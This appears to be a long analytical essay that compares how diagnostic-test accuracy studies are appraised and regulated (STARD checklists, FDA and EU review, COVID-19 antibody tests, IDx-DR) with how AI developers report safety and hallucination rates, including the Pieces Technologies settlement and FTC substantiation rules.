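| 1 | State the questions the review should answer | Once per review |
| 2 | Define the ideal test accuracy trial for each question | Once per review |
| 3 | Draw a flow diagram | Once per study |
| 4 | Choose which accuracy estimates to assess | Once per study |
| 5 | Judge the risk of bias and whether the estimate applies to the question | For each estimate |
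| 6 | Reach an overall judgement | For each estimate |

In phase 5, reviewers consider the participants, the new test, the target condition and the analysis. For the first three, they also judge whether the study matches their question. A study of adults, for example, can be free of bias and still not match a question about children.

Reviewers compare real studies with the ideal trial from phase 2. Suppose a hospital wants to know how often a language model puts a harmful error into a discharge summary. In the ideal trial, the investigators would take consecutive patients at similar hospitals and run the product exactly as the vendor sells it. Two doctors would independently check each summary against the patient's full record, and the analysis would include every summary. Once the hospital has written this trial down, it can list how a vendor's study falls short of it, even if nobody ever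 carries the trial out.

Judging each estimate rather than the whole study matters because one study can contain good and bad figures. Suppose the vendor reports that an AI grader found harmful errors in 2% of 1,000 summaries, and that doctors found them in 6 of 100 summaries drawn at random from the same set. The first figure has a high risk of bias because the grader may miss errors that doctors notice. The second has a much lower risk, although its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 2.8% to 12.5%. A reviewer who gave the whole study one rating would rate the doctors' figure too harshly or the grader's too leniently.

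System cards contain dozens of estimates of very uneven quality, so they need this kind of appraisal even more than medical papers do. At present they mostly get it from individual critics, such as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many of them at length. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his review of Anthropic's latest models, Mowshowitz (2026) explains that after so many cards "I focus on what is new". That is a sensible use of a critic's time, but a weakness that persists across cards may then get less attention each time. Reviewers who asked the same questions about every card would be less likely to overlook it.

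### Reporting guidance for AI evaluations

Medical researchers have produced most of the detailed checklists for language models. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) adapts an older guideline for prediction models to healthcare studies that use language models. It has 19 main items, 14 of which apply to every kind of study, and the team plans to keep updating it as the technology changes. Radiologists and other specialists produced the *REporting checklist for FoundatIon and large laNguagE models (REFINE)* (2026), which also covers models that interpret images, and publicly archived their protocol before they began. Both guidelines are for reporting medical research, and a company that publishes a system card is not required to follow either.

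STREAM is closer to what a system card needs. McCaslin and colleagues proposed it in August 2025 as a voluntary standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, starting with chemical and biological ones. They consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. Developers who follow it explain what each test measures, how they ran it and how the results affected their decisions, and can fill in a three-page template.

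NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks applies to benchmarks on any subject and covers the process from choosing a benchmark to reporting the results.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and offer ten recommendations and a checklist for designers. In 166 of the benchmarks (79%), the designers rely mainly or entirely on the share of responses that pass or fail, and they typically give no confidence interval. Only 36 distinguish between more and less serious harms, and the designers of only 14 justify their scale with earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy. The checklist is for people who build benchmarks, while STREAM is for developers describing how they used one. A sound safety claim needs both good design and full reporting, because a developer can report every detail of a test that measures the wrong thing.

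### A system card summary against the checklist

For the summary of a study, the STARD-AI group refers authors to STARD for Abstracts, a shorter list of 11 items. *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts* (McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor, 2022) applied this list to 51 conference abstracts about AI systems that read pathology slides. On average, the abstracts included 5.8 of the items. All of them included the study's objectives, but only 8 included an accuracy estimate with a measure of its precision, and none included a registration number. The abstracts contained 30 different performance measures in total. Overall accuracy was the most common, appearing in 30 abstracts, while sensitivity appeared in only 10.

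A system card's executive summary serves a similar purpose to an abstract. The table below applies the same list to the passage on safeguards and harmlessness in Anthropic's September 2026 summary for Claude Opus 5.5. It treats each test prompt as a participant and the model's behaviour as what the evaluation tries to measure. The ratings are the author's own.

| Item | What Anthropic reports in the passage | Rating |
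|---|---|---|
| Names a measure of accuracy | The rate of harmless responses to single prompts | Reported |
| Objectives | To test compliance with its usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity | Reported |
| Planned before or after data collection | Calls the evaluations "standard" and ran them before release, but not when it wrote the prompts | Partly reported |
| Eligibility and setting | Topics, and whether conversations had one turn or several, but not the source of the prompts | Partly reported |
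| Consecutive, random or convenience sample | Nothing | Absent |
| The test and the reference standard | Which model it tested, but not who or what judged the responses | Partly reported |
| Numbers with and without the condition | No count of harmful or benign prompts | Absent |
| Estimates and their precision | No rates; one difference was "within the margin of error" | Absent |
| General interpretation | Performance was broadly comparable to Claude Opus 5 | Reported |
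| Implications for use | Which topics got better or worse, but not what users should do about it | Partly reported |
| Registration | Nothing | Absent |

Another reader might rate some items differently. In *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines*, two reviewers who applied the full STARD list to ultrasound studies agreed only moderately (kappa 0.54). An item that Anthropic left out of the summary may still be in the body of the card.

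Still, without numbers, a reader of the summary can't tell how large a reported change is. Anthropic describes the rate of harmless responses to single prompts as "slightly lower" than the previous model's. This could mean a fall from 99.9% to 99.8%, which adds one harmful response per 1,000 prompts, or from 99% to 97%, which adds 20. One more line giving the two rates and the number of prompts would have made the size of the change clear.

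Anthropic has given more usable figures for factual errors. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the company's card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 12.1% of the questions in a multilingual test incorrectly and was unsure on 55.2%. If the remaining 32.7% were correct, about 27% of the answers it gave were wrong. Readers can calculate the 27% figure because Anthropic reported abstentions separately, much as studies that follow STARD report unclear results.

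### Whether checklists improve studies

Many researchers regard checklists as paperwork, and the early evidence partly supports them. Bossuyt and colleagues report that studies included only 1.4 more items on average after the first STARD checklist appeared (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.2). Reporting might have improved over those years anyway, so the checklist may not account for all of this small gain. The 74 ultrasound studies included only 19.7 of 30 items on average, and only 5 of them cited STARD.

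Reporting seems to be better when a journal requires the checklist. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* compared studies published in *Radiology* before and after the journal made the checklist compulsory. The score rose significantly, although the median for all 66 studies was still only 18.5 of 29 items. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* (Stahl, Tietz and colleagues, 2022), found a lower average in *European Radiology*, which from 2017 encouraged authors to follow the checklist but did not require it. The two journals differ in other ways, such as which authors they attract, so the requirement may not explain the whole gap.

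The averages also overstate the quality of the reporting. Every ultrasound study included its background and objectives, which authors would have written without a checklist. In *Radiology*, the items that most needed improvement were cut-offs fixed in advance, unclear and missing results, sample size calculations and the two-by-two table. Readers need these items to judge bias, so a paper can score two thirds of the available points and still be impossible to appraise.

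None of these studies measured whether the research itself improved, so the case for checklists rests partly on what readers can do with the extra information. Yu and colleagues' own paper contains a good example. They propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real use. They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, but two rows of their table are wrong.

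| Content | Not refused | Share of real requests | Printed result | Correct product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 1.15% | 0.15% |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 0.12% | 0.90% |

Swapping the two shares of real requests reproduces the printed results, since 19.4% of 5.93% is 1.15%. Yu and colleagues therefore probably mixed up the two shares, either in the calculation or in the table. The location of the error matters because violence and extremism are the larger problem if the printed results are correct, but sexual content is if the printed inputs are correct. Nobody outside the team could have noticed the mistake if they had published only the results. It does not affect their survey of the 210 benchmarks.

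A completed checklist also makes gaps easy to find. In one copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, filled in for a preprint, 9 of the 48 entries are blank, including those for the planned sample size, any analysis of errors and fairness, and the registration number. Some of this information may be elsewhere in the paper, but a reviewer knows at once what to ask. The filled entries need checking too. The entry for ethics and fairness is only "Methods", so a reader knows where to look but not whether the paper dealt with the subject.

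A few checklist items can improve the study as well as the report if researchers read them early enough. Researchers can't truthfully report a planned sample size or a cut-off fixed in advance unless they made those choices before they saw the results. If they first read the checklist when they submit the paper, they can only report what they failed to do, so the EQUATOR Network advises researchers to use reporting guidelines early in their work.

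AI developers publish their own system cards, so no editor can send one back because the sample size is missing. Experience at radiology journals suggests that developers will only partly comply with a voluntary standard such as STREAM, and will most often skip the items that would expose bias. A large customer could take the editor's place by refusing to consider a model until the developer supplies a short list of those items: the source and number of cases, what happened to every case that dropped out, how the developer checked its grader, and the full table of results.

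## How regulators review diagnostic tests before and after sale

An outside reviewer can usually keep a diagnostic test off the market, so the manufacturer cannot skip the awkward parts of a checklist as easily as an AI developer can. In the United States the reviewer is the FDA, whose *Overview of IVD Regulation* covers in vitro diagnostics (IVDs), which are tests on blood, tissue and other specimens from the body. These tests rarely injure patients directly. The agency therefore judges their safety mainly by how false positives and false negatives would affect patients' health, which makes a claim about accuracy also a claim about safety.

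### Three routes to market

The FDA assigns each test to one of three classes based on how much control it thinks the test needs. The shares in the table are the FDA's approximate figures.

| Class | Share of tests | Usual route to market |
|---|---|---|
| I (low risk) | 45% | Generally no review before sale |
| II (moderate risk) | 50% | 510(k) or De Novo, though some tests are exempt |
| III (high risk) | 5% | Premarket approval |

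In a 510(k) submission, the manufacturer shows that its test is at least as safe and effective as one already legally on sale, called the predicate. If a new kind of test has no predicate and its risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer can make a De Novo request, and the FDA decides what controls tests of that kind need. Later manufacturers can cite the new test as their predicate. For a high-risk test, the manufacturer needs premarket approval and must show that the test itself is safe and effective.

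None of this necessarily involves a clinical trial. The FDA rarely requires a prospective study, in which investigators recruit patients and then test them. For most 510(k)s it accepts laboratory studies on patients' specimens, although it regularly asks for enough clinical information about those specimens to estimate sensitivity and specificity, or percent agreement. According to the US National Institutes of Health's *Regulatory Knowledge Guide for In Vitro Diagnostics* (2024), a test using proven technology may need no clinical study if it matches its predicate in the laboratory.

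Manufacturers can ask the FDA for advice on a planned study through a Pre-Submission, in which they send questions and receive a written reply or a meeting. The process is voluntary and the advice binds neither side, but the agency encourages it when the technology is new, the statistics are complex or the right comparison method is unclear. If a study doesn't use a reference standard, the label can report only percent agreement, however many patients the company recruited. The FDA therefore recommends contacting the agency before collecting any data.

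### One decision: IDx-DR

The FDA publishes summaries of the evidence behind many of its decisions, including its April 2018 authorisation of IDx-DR through the De Novo route. IDx-DR is an AI system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. It was the first device the FDA allowed to give a screening result without a clinician also interpreting the images.

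The company enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. A specialist reading centre determined who had more than mild retinopathy, using more detailed images than the AI system received. The analysis included 819 people.

| | More than mild retinopathy | No or mild retinopathy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR positive | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| IDx-DR negative | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

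Sensitivity was 87.4% (95% score interval about 82% to 91%) and specificity was 89.5% (about 87% to 92%). The positive predictive value was 73% (173/238) in a group where 24% had the condition. In a clinic where only 10% had it, the value would be about 48%, so about half of the referrals would be unnecessary.

The authorisation covers only adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, photographed with a particular model of camera. A reader can check the percentages, see that 81 of the 900 people are missing from the analysis, and judge whether a local clinic resembles the ones in the study. Anthropic's summary of its harmlessness tests for Claude Opus 5.5 gave no counts or rates, so a reader cannot do any of this.

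In 2020 the FDA cleared a competing system, EyeArt, through the shorter 510(k) route, with IDx-DR as the predicate. EyeArt's maker had run its own clinical study, so the shorter route did not lead to weaker evidence in this case.

### The European regulation

The European Union's current regulation on in vitro diagnostics, adopted in 2017, requires manufacturers to show scientific validity, analytical performance and clinical performance. Some blood tests, for example, check for heart attacks by measuring troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. For such a test, scientific validity means that raised troponin is associated with heart attacks. Analytical performance means that the test measures troponin correctly. Clinical performance means that its results distinguish patients who are having a heart attack from others in the intended population.

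These requirements transfer well to AI safety evaluations, many of which measure a proxy for danger. An evaluator might ask a model 100 questions about laboratory protocols and score the answers without error, which would be good analytical performance. The score would still be weak evidence about danger unless knowing protocols is associated with being able to help someone make a weapon. AI developers publish far more about how models score on such tests than about whether the scores predict harm.

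The EU has found its requirements hard to put into practice. Under the old rules, manufacturers certified most tests themselves, and only about 8% of tests needed a check by a notified body, a private organisation that governments authorise to certify products. The new regulation raised the share to about 80%, and there were too few notified bodies to do the work. The regulation took effect in May 2022, but the EU has extended the deadlines for older tests twice. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, the highest-risk older tests can stay on sale until the end of 2027 if their manufacturers meet certain conditions, and the last groups until the end of 2029. As a result, many tests on the European market are still sold under the old rules at the end of 2026, nine years after the EU decided those rules were inadequate. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the new regulation.

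A government that required outside review of AI evaluations could easily repeat this mistake. It would need enough qualified reviewers before the requirement began.

### What happens after sale

Even a well-run study can miss problems that appear only in wider use. US manufacturers must notify the FDA when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, and must report certain malfunctions. Hospitals and laboratories must report such deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and such injuries to the manufacturer. Most recalls are voluntary, but the FDA can order one in the rare cases where a company refuses to recall a dangerous product.

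Incident reports cover only the failures that someone notices. A laboratory notices at once when an analyser stops working, but a patient who receives a false negative may never learn that the test was wrong. Regulators therefore cannot calculate an error rate from the number of reports. AI developers who rely on user complaints likewise miss the errors that users don't notice.

Software adds another difficulty because its makers may want to update it every few months. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission. Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to agree to a predetermined change control plan when it authorises a device. In its December 2024 final guidance on AI devices, the agency asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer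 can then release updates that follow the plan without a new submission.

Suppose the maker of a retinal system wants to support a second camera. Its plan might require it to test the new version on 400 patients whose images it has not used in training, and allow release only if the lower confidence limits for sensitivity and specificity are both at least 80%. The company could not use the plan to add glaucoma detection, because that would be a new intended use. A competitor that later cites the system as a predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, so changes made under the plan cannot lower the standard for others.

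Such a plan would suit small updates to a language model, such as a change to its safety filters. It would work less well for a new general-purpose model, because the developer cannot list in advance everything the model will do differently. For example, OpenAI probably could not have written a plan for GPT-5.6 that covered the cybersecurity abilities of GPT-6 Astra.

### Antibody tests in 2020

In the spring of 2020, the FDA let companies sell COVID-19 serology (antibody) tests without reviewing them first. The decision followed a shortage of working tests for the virus itself. For most of February, the only COVID-19 test authorised in the US came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and contamination during manufacturing had made many of its kits unusable. According to *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), an investigation by the HHS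 Office of Inspector General, the health department's watchdog, the FDA assumed that dozens of public laboratories were using the CDC test, but learned on 21 February that only seven were. The law firm Mintz wrote in *Rough Seas for COVID-19 Serology Tests Lead to Course Correction by FDA* (2020) that the lenient serology policy was widely seen as an overcorrection.

The 16 March policy covered antibody tests, which detect the immune system's response to a past infection. A company could sell one without authorisation if it had validated the test, notified the FDA and included certain warnings. Normally, only laboratories certified for complex testing could use these tests. The FDA wanted its reviewers to concentrate on tests for current infection, and it expected researchers to use antibody tests mainly to learn how far the virus had spread.

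Within two weeks, 37 manufacturers had told the agency they planned to sell such tests, according to Fierce Biotech. By the end of April, 164 commercial tests were on the market. Some performed poorly, and some sellers falsely advertised FDA approval or said their tests could diagnose COVID-19. MedTech Dive reported that FDA officials partly blamed government figures who had promoted antibody tests as a way to reopen the economy.

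The FDA revised its policy on 4 May, when it had authorised only 12 antibody tests. Shah and Shuren (2020), in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*, explained that commercial manufacturers would have to apply for authorisation, with their data, within 10 business days. The agency also expected tests to have an overall sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 95%. If a test separately reported IgM, a type of antibody that appears early, the agency expected a sensitivity of at least 70% for IgM.

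Meanwhile, the National Cancer Institute had begun testing the products itself. One official told the inspector general that, to the agency's knowledge, the US government had never before formally tested diagnostic products and used the results to make regulatory decisions. The institute tested each product on a panel of 30 blood samples with antibodies and 80 antibody-free samples collected before 2020. The table shows some of the results the FDA published, with predictive values for a population in which 5% of people have antibodies.

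| Manufacturer | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott (Architect) | 27/30 (90.0%) | 80/80 (100%) | 100% | Authorised |
| Biohit | 29/30 (96.7%) | 76/80 (95.0%) | 50.4% | Authorised |
| AutoBio | 28/30 (93.3%) | 79/80 (98.8%) | 79.7% | Authorisation revoked |
| Chembio (DPP) | 23/28 (82.1%) | 65/80 (81.2%) | 18.7% | Authorisation revoked |
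| Nantong Egens | 23/30 (76.7%) | 40/80 (50.0%) | 7.5% | Removed from FDA list |
| BTNX (June 2020) | 30/30 (100%) | 78/80 (97.5%) | 67.8% | Withdrawn by company |

The Nantong Egens test flagged half of the samples that had no antibodies. Chembio's test gave fewer false positives, but if 1,000 people took it and 50 had antibodies, it would flag about 41 of those 50 and 178 of the other 950. About four out of five people with a positive result might wrongly conclude that they had already had the virus.

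Chembio's case matters most for designing a review system because the FDA had authorised the test. When the FDA revoked the authorisation in June 2020, it said that both the company's data and the government's evaluation showed more false results than expected and more than the label stated. Reviewing the manufacturer's paperwork had not prevented this. AutoBio's test had good overall sensitivity but detected IgM in only 15 of 30 samples. The American Hospital Association's *FDA revokes authorization for antibody test* (2020) reported that the agency concluded the test was unlikely to be effective at detecting those antibodies.

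A panel of 110 samples was enough to identify the worst products, but it could not measure the good ones precisely. Abbott's predictive value of 100% had a confidence interval starting at 46%, because a perfect score on 80 samples is compatible with a specificity of 95.4%. The FDA also warned that the samples were not randomly chosen and that the results might not apply to blood from a finger prick. But nearly every product was tested on the same number of samples under similar conditions, so buyers could compare products far better using these results than using the manufacturers' own studies.

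By early 2021, the FDA had found that two thirds of the authorisation requests for antibody tests evaluated at the institute lacked adequate performance data. It had removed 225 tests from its list, sent 15 warning letters and put 88 firms on an import alert. Removal did not always mean a test was inaccurate, as BTNX's results show. The FDA also removed tests whose manufacturers had withdrawn them or failed to apply in time, as Clinical Lab Products explained. In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, senior FDA officials Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel called the March policy "flawed" and wrote that with hindsight they would not have allowed sales without authorisation. They recommended that the government set up independent testing capacity before the next outbreak, according to excerpts in Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA's Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (2021).

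Strict review also had drawbacks. *FDA Oversight of COVID-19 Tests*, a report by the US Congress's watchdog, GAO, found that the FDA received nearly 3,400 requests for emergency authorisation by the end of 2021, and that the average review time rose from 3 days to 65. Two stakeholders told GAO that requiring authorisation at the start of the pandemic may have held back testing when the country needed it most, and industry associations credited the lighter rules with making more tests available quickly. But one antibody test stayed on the FDA's list for 359 days before the agency refused to authorise it. A regulator that lets products onto the market before reviewing them needs a firm deadline for the review.

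The FDA stopped adding unreviewed tests to its lists in November 2021. The GAO found that the FDA still had no policy on when to end such leniency in a future emergency. Permanent rules for rapid COVID-19 tests have since replaced the improvised ones, and the FDA's 2026 order contains the performance goal.

### Clearance by resemblance

The 510(k) route saves work by relying on what the FDA already knows about the predicate, but small losses in detection can accumulate from one test to the next. Suppose the first test in a series detects 90% of infected people, and each new test detects 95% of the people its predecessor detected and nobody its predecessor missed. Every manufacturer could truthfully report 95% positive agreement with its predicate, but the fifth successor would detect only about 70% of infected people. The FDA can prevent this by asking for well-characterised clinical specimens,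 as it often does. In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, recommended replacing the 510(k) process for moderate-risk devices because it was not designed to establish that they are safe and effective.

AI developers often make a similar argument. Anthropic, for example, described Claude Opus 5.5 as broadly comparable to Claude Opus 5 on harmlessness. The comparison is useful to someone who has good evidence about the older model. Without that evidence, it shows only that the two models behave alike.

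The public evidence behind many AI medical devices is also thin. Eric Wu and colleagues examined 130 devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020, and reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2021 that 126 had been evaluated only retrospectively, on data collected earlier. For 93 of the 130, the public documents did not report an evaluation at more than one site. The documents gave no sample size for 59, and the median for the others was 300. The FDA may have seen more evidence than these public summaries contain, but a hospital choosing a device cannot rely on evidence it has not seen. A system tested at one site may fail on another hospital's scanners or patients.

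Recalls suggest that some of these gaps matter. In 2025 Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* that 60 of 950 authorised AI devices had accounted for 182 recalls, and that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The FDA's public list of AI devices had passed 1,200 by mid-2025, so the number of products is growing much faster than the evidence on how they perform in use.

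### Tests that laboratories make for themselves

A laboratory can also design a test and run it on its own premises without selling kits. The FDA has long regarded these laboratory-developed tests as devices, but for decades it mostly chose not to enforce its rules on them because they were simple and local. Many are now complex and available nationwide. The agency analysed the first 125 requests from laboratories for emergency authorisation of COVID-19 tests and found design or validation problems in 82.

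In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule to phase in its requirements for laboratory-developed tests (LDTs). According to Emergo by UL, a consultancy, laboratories would have had three and a half years to apply for approval of high-risk tests and four years to submit 510(k)s. Two laboratory associations sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck the rule down. The court reasoned that Congress had created a separate system for laboratory testing in 1988 and put a different agency, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), in charge of it, according to Venable's *Federal District Court Vacates FDA’s LDT Final Rule* (2025). The FDA withdrew the rule in September 2025 (Law, *FDA scraps ‘Final Rule’ classifying LDTs as medical devices*, 2025).

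The 1988 law regulates how laboratories work. Laboratories that run complex tests must meet standards for staff and quality control, undergo inspections, and take part in proficiency testing, in which an outside body sends them samples and checks their answers. A laboratory could meet these standards and still offer a test that measures a substance accurately but has little value for diagnosis. In European terms, the test would have good analytical performance but might lack scientific validity.

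Laboratory professionals have a serious case against FDA oversight of the tests they develop. In a letter to CMS, the Association for Molecular Pathology (2026) argues that laboratories need to develop tests quickly and have performed excellently in proficiency surveys for a decade or more. It cites a 2018 comparison of laboratory-developed and FDA-approved tests for mutations in three cancer genes, in which both kinds were correct more than 97% of the time. This is good evidence that competent laboratories can match approved products on common tests. It is weaker evidence about new or unusual tests, for which no survey may exist, and laboratories may take more care with samples they know are being checked.

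Even the 1988 system may soon be loosened. CMS asked for public comments on its rules by 14 September 2026, and Sundling (2026), a pathologist, wrote in *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing* that a deregulatory proposal was expected to follow. Sundling argues for stronger rules instead, noting that Congress passed the original law after negligent laboratories had harmed patients, including by missing diagnoses on cervical smears.

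### When lighter review makes sense

In January 2024 the FDA announced that it intended to move most class III (high-risk) diagnostics to class II, so that manufacturers could use the less strict 510(k) route. Most of these tests detect infectious diseases or help doctors decide which patients should receive a particular drug. The FDA expects the change to bring in more manufacturers, increase competition and give patients better access to tests.

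That plan has advanced this autumn. The FDA has proposed reclassifying tissue tests that determine whether a cancer patient gets a targeted drug, according to *The FDA Wants to Cut a $636,732 Toll on Cancer Tests* (Gayed, 2026). The filing fee would fall from $636,732 to $28,653, which could matter a great deal to a small company. Gayed, who writes for investors, notes that one of the two dominant manufacturers had asked for the change and that the FDA's own count of safety problems supports it.

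The risk to an individual patient has not fallen. Someone with a false negative may miss a drug that would have worked, and someone with a false positive may take one that does not. But the FDA knows more about these tests than it did in 1998, when they entered the strictest class. It had no such accumulated record for the antibody tests of March 2020. The comparison therefore offers limited support to either side in the debate over licensing frontier AI, because a regulator can relax its requirements as evidence accumulates, but someone has to collect that evidence while the requirements are still strict.

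## What the law asks of AI accuracy claims

In the United States, no agency has to approve a hallucination rate before a developer publishes it. The main legal limit is a general advertising rule that requires a company to have adequate evidence for a factual claim before making it.

### Evidence before the claim

The rule comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC reasons that advertisers who make a factual claim also imply that they have a reasonable basis for it. A company without that basis has deceived its customers even if the claim later turns out to be true.

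How much evidence is reasonable depends on the claim. Since a 1972 case about Pfizer's sunburn treatment, the FTC has considered the kind of product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence, and what experts in the field would expect. If an advertisement refers to a level of proof, as in "tests show", the company must have at least that much. The FTC demanded randomised trials from POM Wonderful, which had advertised that its pomegranate juice could treat or prevent disease. In 2015 a federal appeals court agreed that the company needed at least one.

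The same rule covers AI. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026) lists four recent cases: the one about Workado's text detector and the three below.

| Company | What it advertised | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | A "robot lawyer" that could replace a human one | It had never tested whether the output was as good as a lawyer's |
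| IntelliVision | Face recognition free of racial and gender bias | It lacked the evidence, and had trained the software on far fewer faces than it said |
| Evolv Technologies | Scanners that detect weapons and ignore harmless objects | The scanners missed weapons in schools and flagged harmless belongings |

In these cases, "competent and reliable" evidence has meant, roughly, tests that qualified people carry out objectively, using methods that experts accept as accurate. The order against IntelliVision goes furthest, requiring the company to record the dates, methods and results of its tests, the source and number of the images, how many different people appear in them, and anything that contradicts the results. Several of these items are also in the STARD-AI checklist, although IntelliVision only has to keep the records, not publish them.

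The FTC's standard does not include any numbers. Suppose a company advertises that its software makes a serious error in fewer than 1% of medical summaries, because doctors found one such error in 200 summaries. The observed rate is 0.5%, but the 95% confidence interval reaches 2.8%. If a diagnostic regulator had set a performance goal of 1% for the upper limit, the company would know it had failed. Under the FTC's standard, the company decides whether 200 summaries are enough, and learns whether the agency agrees only if the agency investigates.

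The FTC brought more than a dozen cases about exaggerated AI claims in 2025, according to *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026), a law firm's review of the agency's enforcement. Many of the cases concerned claims made to other businesses, and the same evidence rule applies to those claims. Vendors can also be liable for supplying misleading marketing material for others to use. A developer that gives its business customers an unsupported hallucination rate could therefore be liable when those customers repeat it in their advertising.

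The duty also depends on what the company chooses to say. According to Sayyed, the law does not cover puffery, meaning vague boasts that nobody takes literally, such as "Like an expert in your pocket." A developer with weak evidence is therefore legally safer publishing a slogan than an error rate, although the error rate would be more useful to customers. Diagnostic manufacturers usually cannot avoid scrutiny of their evidence by saying less, because the FDA must see evidence of performance before most tests that carry real risk go on sale.

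### Pieces Technologies and the one-in-100,000 claim

The best-known dispute over a hallucination rate took place under state law. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' records and drafts doctors' progress notes. By September 2024 it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries of hospital stays, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. At least four major Texas hospitals used its products.

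In advertising to hospitals, Pieces claimed a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000 and a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%, which is the same number. Hospitals could not tell from these figures whether "severe" and "critical" meant different kinds of error.

Texas attorney general Ken Paxton investigated the company under the state's law against deceptive trade practices. His office interviewed the company and obtained extensive documents about how it classified hallucinations and calculated its rates. The office then alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the accuracy and safety of the products. It did not announce a corrected rate or respond when Healthcare Dive asked how it had conducted the investigation.

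Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said its error rate was accurate. It also said the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. According to the company, the agreement did not mention the safety of its products or include evidence that the public interest was at risk. Pieces said it had spent several years building its own system for classifying hallucinations in clinical summaries because the industry had no standard one.

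A spokesperson described that system to Healthcare Dive. The company selects summaries at random, and a second AI system flags any that may contain a severe hallucination. A doctor reviews the flagged summaries, decides whether the error is severe and corrects it. Random selection is a strength, and Pieces had millions of summaries, more than enough to support a rate this low. But if doctors read only the flagged summaries, the rate leaves out every error the second system misses.

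The effect could be large. Suppose the company samples a million summaries and doctors confirm 9 severe errors among those flagged, a rate of 0.9 per 100,000. If the second system catches only 30% of severe errors, the sample contains about 30, or 3 per 100,000, three times the advertised limit. Doctors would have to read about 48,000 unflagged summaries, on average, to find one of the 21 missed errors. Planting known errors and counting how many the system catches would take much less work. The account Pieces gave to Healthcare Dive omits that detection rate, the number of summaries sampled, and whether the advertised rate counted errors before or after doctors corrected them.

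The two sides signed an "assurance of voluntary compliance", which includes no financial penalty. Rangel (2024), in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, and Healthcare Dive describe the main terms:

- If Pieces uses an accuracy metric in its marketing, it must clearly disclose the definition and the method of calculation.
- It must not make false, misleading or unsubstantiated claims about accuracy, or about how it measures accuracy.
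- It must tell current and future customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products.
- It must inform its directors and employees of the agreement and accept monitoring by the state.

The agreement lasts for five years, though Pieces could ask to end it after one.

The first term would have helped a careful hospital. Once the hospital knew the method, it could have asked how often the second AI system misses an error. But the agreement does not require Pieces to measure its error rate in any particular way, have an outsider check it, or publish a rate at all. Nobody outside the investigation knows whether the claimed rate of 1 in 100,000 was right. The agreement also binds only Pieces, so a competitor can advertise a hallucination rate without defining it until a regulator objects.

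### The FTC's proposal on "suppressed accuracy"

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a different use of its powers, concerning why an AI system gives a wrong answer rather than how often. President Trump had ordered the agency in December 2025 to explain how Section 5 applies when state laws require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC responded with its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which the commissioners approved for public comment by two votes to none.

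The FTC argues that AI companies have told the public through their marketing, directly or by implication, that their systems aim to give the best output that technology and resources allow. On this view, a company that secretly designs its system to pursue another objective has deceived its users. The proposal's main example is a developer that trains a model to override correct answers to compensate for "historical injustices". The FTC also cites Colorado's AI law, which it says could push companies to distort accurate results to avoid liability for discrimination.

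The proposal excludes ordinary hallucinations. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) explains that errors caused by a model's technical or resource limits do not by themselves violate Section 5. Suppose one medical chatbot gets 20% of questions wrong because it is a weak model, and another gets only 2% wrong, but because its developer secretly trained it to play down the side effects of drugs. The proposal would apply only to the second. The first chatbot's developer would still break the older evidence rule if it advertised 95% accuracy, because the exclusion covers errors and not false claims about how common they are.

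A company could pursue other objectives if it told users clearly. It could not put the disclosure in its terms of service, and the disclosure would have to be more prominent and last longer the further the company's design departed from what users expect.

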